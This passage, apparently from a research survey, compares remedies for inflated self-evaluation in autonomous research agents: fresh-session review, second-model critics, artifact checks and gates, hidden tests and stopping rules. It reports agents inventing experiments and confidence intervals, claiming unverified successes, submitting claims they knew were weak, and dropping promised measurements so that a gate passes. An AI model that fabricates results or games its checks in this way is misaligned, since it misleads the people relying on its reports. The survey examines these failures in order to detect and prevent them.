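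The contrast with Jr. AI Scientist needs a different explanation, because its reviewers and the subagent in the case studies both saw only the manuscript, so an invented experiment could have raised the score in either system. But the agents in the case studies could run a real experiment when a reviewer asked for one, while the writing agent in Jr. AI Scientist received its feedback after the experiments had ended. Jr. AI Scientist also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The low rate of invented results for Claude Opus 4.8 in AutoResearchEval suggests that newer models may invent results less often, even without days to run more experiments.

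The agents in the case studies also knew they would be evaluated with a conference review form, which may have made them more careful. The case studies cover only two runs. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same research failures, but a behavior that occurs in one run out of ten could easily not appear in any of the three.

Finally, the studies counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments, while the judge in AutoResearchEval also counted overstated conclusions drawn from honest experiments. The tabular-data paper might well have failed under that broader standard, since the agent had identified the weakness in the paper's main claim and submitted it anyway.

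## Does a fresh session, a second model or an outside check help?

The agents in the two case studies sent each new PDF to a referee in a fresh session, with no record of the earlier exchange. This is the easiest remedy for inflated self-evaluation. A harness can also use a different model for the review, check the paper's claims against files and tests, or change the rule that ends the loop. Each remedy addresses a different cause of inflation. Most of the evidence comes from short texts and code, not research papers.

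### Reviewing in a fresh session

A fresh session addresses only the causes that depend on a shared context, such as self-attribution bias and the influence of earlier scores.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a fresh session helps a model find errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, the model planted five errors in each text, such as off-by-one bugs in code and wrong numbers in scripts. It then looked for the 150 errors under four conditions.

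| Session | What the critic sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same, first review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh | The text and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Precision (P) is the share of the critic's findings that match a planted error, and recall (R) is the share of planted errors that the critic finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. A critic that reports ten findings and catches two of five planted errors has a precision of 20%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 27%. Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the last column can't be calculated exactly from the other two.

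Review in a fresh session scored 6.9 points higher than a second review in the same session, a statistically significant difference. It scored 1.5 points higher than one ordinary self-review, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.26).

The first version of Song's paper reported a significant advantage over all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records and found that the fresh session had come first in only one of three runs, with an F1 of 37.2% in that run and about 24% in the other two. Song also excluded one run of ordinary self-review because the script that wrote its result files already contained 92% of the findings word for word, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. Including that run, which had a low F1 of 19.4%, would make all three differences significant again. The other records are uncertain too, because Song kept no raw model output for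 any of these reviews.

Song's small difference seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' results, in which a model separated good patches from bad ones much better in a fresh context. This may be because Khullar and colleagues' models had made the errors themselves, while Song's model planted them in other sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no reasoning that defended them. If a shared context does harm because it contains the author's justifications, tests with planted errors will understate the benefit of reviewing in a fresh one.

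Song's critics listed errors but gave no scores, so the study can't show whether a fresh session reduces inflation. The most direct evidence still comes from Pan and colleagues' offline judge, whose scores stayed close to human scores when it saw each essay without the earlier exchange.

### More reviews, more false alarms

A harness could also open several fresh sessions in sequence. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this on the same 30 texts. In one condition, the critic reviewed a text and asked questions, a separate session answered them, and a third session reviewed the text again with access to the questions and answers.

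The extra round raised the number of planted errors found per text from 2.6 to 3.0, but it also raised the number of false positives (findings that match no planted error) from 5.2 to 8.5, or by 62%. F1 fell from 37.6% to 30.3%. The starting F1 is higher than in the first study because Song had improved the program that matches findings to errors. In half of the texts, the extra round found no new planted error. In a pilot, some reviewers also began to criticize the answers in the conversation instead of the text.

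Song's explanation is that asking for another review produces speculative complaints once the easy errors have run out. This doesn't fit the condition with the lowest F1 (26.3%), where the second reviewer saw only the text and had no sign of an earlier review. The two reviews together contained 18.4 findings, about twice the 9.3 of a single review, which is what you would get if a program joined the lists from two ordinary reviews. Song also counts a second report of the same planted error as a wrong finding when calculating precision. Without those duplicates, the drop in F1 would be roughly half as large.

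The false positives still matter for a revision loop. In the condition with questions and answers, the second round added about nine of them for each additional planted error it found. Some may be real faults that Song did not plant, but an author that acts on every complaint will make many unnecessary changes. If the critic then raises its score because the author followed its advice, those changes inflate the score.

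### Handing the review to another model

A critic with different weights has no special familiarity with the author's style and may have knowledge that the author lacks, so it could reduce both self-preference and shared blind spots.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, gave the same 30 texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single review by GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 28.6% for Claude in a fresh session, but the difference is not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the three, had an F1 of 24.0%, below that of Claude's ordinary self-review.

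The difference was larger for pairs of reviews. Claude found 56 of the 150 errors in one fresh session, and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point gain from using a second model is significant, and other combinations of runs gave a similar advantage.

But GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own, so the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song checked this on the 29 texts for which every review had succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of the 145 errors in those texts and two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The matching program may also have undercounted the errors Claude found, because it compared the wording of reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, and Claude wrote 20 of its 30 reviews in that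 run in English.

Two models from different companies still miss many of the same things. If Claude's misses had nothing to do with GPT-5.4's, the pair should have found

1 − (1 − 0.373)(1 − 0.427) = 0.64

of the errors, or 96. They found 85. Some errors are probably hard for any model to notice, and the pair missed 65 altogether.

The better critic also depended on the kind of text. On tutorials, F1 was between 30% and 42% for the other companies' models and between 17% and 25% for Claude. On code, Claude's fresh review had the highest F1, at 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance. Still, a research project contains both code and prose, so one critic may not suit all of it.

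A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song used a keyword search to attribute 187 false positives to such gaps, and 136 of these were claims that some tool or feature did not exist. An author that acts on such a claim will delete a correct statement.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested reviewers on coding agents' real mistakes. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each reviewed 2,180 implementations of requests from open-source projects. Half of the implementations failed hidden tests, and the other half were correct implementations of the same requests by the same agents.

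None of the ten was a reliable reviewer. Seven models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta summarize this with Youden's J:

J = (share of wrong work rejected) + (share of correct work accepted) − 1

No model had a J above 0.15, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgment. The models reviewed both their own implementations and other models', so changing the reviewer did not solve the problem.

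These results look much worse than Khullar and colleagues' near-perfect ranking of patches, probably because of how Cuadron and Gupta selected their incorrect implementations. In every case an agent had already declared the work complete, usually after its own tests had passed, so the remaining mistakes were ones that a capable agent had missed. A research loop selects for similar mistakes, because each round removes the faults that the critic can see.

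Yang, Li and Li (2026) apply the idea to whole research papers in *ARIS*, the open-source harness behind the Auto Review Loop. By default, one model does the research and a model from another family reviews it. The reviewer is told where the files are and reads them directly, because a summary from the first model could pass on that model's framing. Each round normally opens a new thread, so ARIS combines a second model with a fresh session.

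In the one run that Yang and colleagues describe, the reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over about eight hours. The system ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence did not support, so some of the rise probably reflects a better paper. But the same reviewer had guided the revisions, and no outside judge scored the paper before and after.

ARIS's developers have not reported an ablation that isolates the effect of the second model, but they outline one for future work. It would use at least 12 paper drafts to compare a single model that critiques itself, two agents based on the same model, and two different models, all with equal computing resources. Three blinded raters would judge the results.

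Yang and colleagues also warn that a loop can overfit to its reviewer's preferences. A second model doesn't prevent this, and it can't detect an invented experiment if it reads only the manuscript, as happened in Jr. AI Scientist.

### Checking claims against files and tests

ARIS checks artifacts in three stages. A reviewer first inspects the evaluation code for faults, such as model-generated answers treated as correct or reported numbers that appear in no output file. The system then labels each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. Finally, a reviewer with no history compares the numbers in the manuscript with the raw files. The first stage is advisory, so the research can continue after it finds a serious fault, but the system can't then mark the affected claims as fully supported. Yang and colleagues don't report how many faults the three stages catch.

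A verification gate is stricter, because it blocks a claim until the required evidence exists. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested two gates on eight small machine-learning tasks that took two to eight minutes each. Before the code runs, the approval gate requires the agent to list the files and measurements that will prove success, and rejects vague criteria and placeholders. Afterwards, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that records experimental runs, to confirm that the run exists, finished and saved the promised files. If the agent promised measurements in a certain range, the gate checks those too.

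Without gates, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet criticized its own work and reported success on all eight tasks, but MLflow confirmed none of these successes. With both gates, seven tasks passed verification and the approval gate blocked the eighth. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

This comparison probably exaggerates how often the first agent was wrong. Without the gates, the agent did not have to record its work in MLflow, so it could complete a task without leaving a record there. Chen also ran each system only once, and the agent may behave differently on another run. Chen argues that one run is enough because a query about a given run always returns the same answer, but this doesn't account for variation in the agent's behavior.

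Chen considers both gates necessary because two of the eight tasks failed with only the verification gate in place. However, the verification gate blocked both claims before they reached the report. The approval gate saved the time the agent would have spent on those runs, but the experiment doesn't show that it stopped any additional false claims.

The approval gate may also let an agent lower its own standard. In one task, the agent promised eight measurements, but its training code produced only five. The gate rejected the plan, so the agent dropped the other three and passed. That made the report more honest, but an agent could drop an essential control experiment in the same way. A research harness would need criteria that the agent can't rewrite.

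A gate of this kind also can't verify that a file's contents are true. The ResearchArena program that fabricated results would pass EviBound's checks if it finished running and saved its output.

A critic that has the data can catch invented details. In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent (2026) used their own revision method on an earlier draft of their paper. Claude Opus 4, working without the experimental data, had invented an ablation study and confidence intervals and had misstated the model names and the agents' roles. A critic with the data found all four problems in the first round. This is a single case, and the data plainly contradicted the errors, but the test used an actual research paper.

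Executable tests can catch mistakes that no model in the loop recognizes. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 coding requests, each building on the code from the previous one. On average, the ten models completed 51% of the chains. In another condition, an outside check ran hidden tests after each request. If the tests failed, the agent learned only that verification had failed, and it could make one repair. Completion rose to 59%.

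The correct verdict caused the improvement, since a new session on the same code without that message did not help. More detailed feedback helped more. For two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as repeating the verdict alone for three rounds. With the repairs, the share of chains in which an agent broke working code also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

False alarms did little damage in this setting. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left the work correct. The agents could run their own tests before resubmitting, but an author rewriting a correct paragraph has no such tests to run.

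There are no hidden tests for most of a research paper, but an outsider can rerun the experiments if the developers release enough material. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

### Deciding when to stop

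A critic that always finds fault can keep a revision loop running after the changes stop being useful. Autoreason addresses this by letting the unrevised draft compete. In each round, one agent criticizes the current draft, another revises it, and a third merges the two versions. Three judges in fresh sessions then rank the current draft, the revision and the merged version without knowing which is which. The current draft wins ties, and the loop stops when that draft has won two rounds in a row.

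SHL0MS and Hermes Agent compared Autoreason with four simpler ways of revising on five business writing tasks, such as a policy for remote work. With Claude Sonnet 4, Autoreason's final documents averaged 27.8 out of 35 points from seven blind judges. Ordinary critique and revision came second with 22.4.

With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, Autoreason came last on the only task of this kind tested. A panel gave its final document 7 points, ranking it below those from all four simpler methods. The loop was still running after 50 rounds, and its judges had preferred the unrevised draft in only 12% of them. Small preferences in each round had apparently led to a poor document. Autoreason came first again when the task had a 500-word limit and a fixed set of facts. All these judges were language models, although SHL0MS and Hermes Agent have prepared blinded documents for human raters.

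Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the decision as a trade-off between improvement and cost. Let x be the best score so far, x′ the best score after one more round, β the value of a point and c the cost of a round. The loop keeps its best version, so the score can't fall. If the expected gain also shrinks as the score rises, the best policy is to stop as soon as

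β · E[x′ − x] ≤ c

This gives one threshold for all rounds. Hammar and colleagues tested it on programming problems with three small commercial models. For every model and value of β they tried, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds.

The scores in that experiment came from running each program and measuring its speed and memory use. A self-score includes the critic's bias, which carries over to any stopping rule that relies on it. Leaving noise aside, s = q + b, so the rule compares the value of the resources a round uses with β times the expected change in q + b, when only the change in q matters. The loop can end too early if the critic is generous, or run too long if the bias grows. Suppose a point is worth 1 and a round uses resources worth 0.2. If each round raises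 quality by 0.1 and the bias by 0.3, the self-score rises by 0.4 and the loop continues, although the improvement is worth less than the resources used.

Keeping the best version doesn't help if the agent's self-score decides which version is best. A revision that lowers quality by 0.2 but raises the self-score's bias by 0.5 will replace a better draft, because its score is 0.3 higher. Autoreason's blind judges avoid bias from the conversation history, but they can still share the preferences of the model that wrote the draft.

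Running a fixed number of rounds avoids the problem, because the self-score no longer affects when the loop ends. Developers could use outside scores on earlier papers to choose that number. In ScientistTwo, the outside reviewer's average score stopped rising after the first round.

### Which remedy addresses which cause?

No study appears to have compared these remedies on the same research papers. The table lists the few tests on papers separately from those on code, planted errors and other writing.

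| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves untouched | Tested on research papers | Tested on other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Self-attribution bias; influence of earlier scores and justifications | Preferences and blind spots in the weights | Partly: AppliedScientist's papers improved more with a memoryless reviewer than with self-criticism, by that reviewer's own scores | Planted errors: no significant gain over one ordinary self-review |
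| Second model | Self-preference; gaps in the author's knowledge | Errors that both models miss; writing for the critic | One ARIS run, with no control | Planted errors: 56.7% found, against 42.7% for two same-model reviews. Code: no reliable reviewer among ten models |
| Artifact checks and gates | Claims without evidence; invented results | False data in real files; weak arguments | One draft, in *Autoreason* | Eight small machine-learning tasks, run once |
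| Outside tests | Mistakes that no model in the loop recognizes | Anything without a test | No | Code: completed chains rose from 51% to 59% |
| Unrevised draft as a candidate | Needless or harmful revisions | The judges' own preferences | One draft, with no control | Business writing: first or last, depending on the model and task |
| Optimal stopping | Rounds that cost more than they add | Any bias in the score | No | Code, with scores from executed tests |
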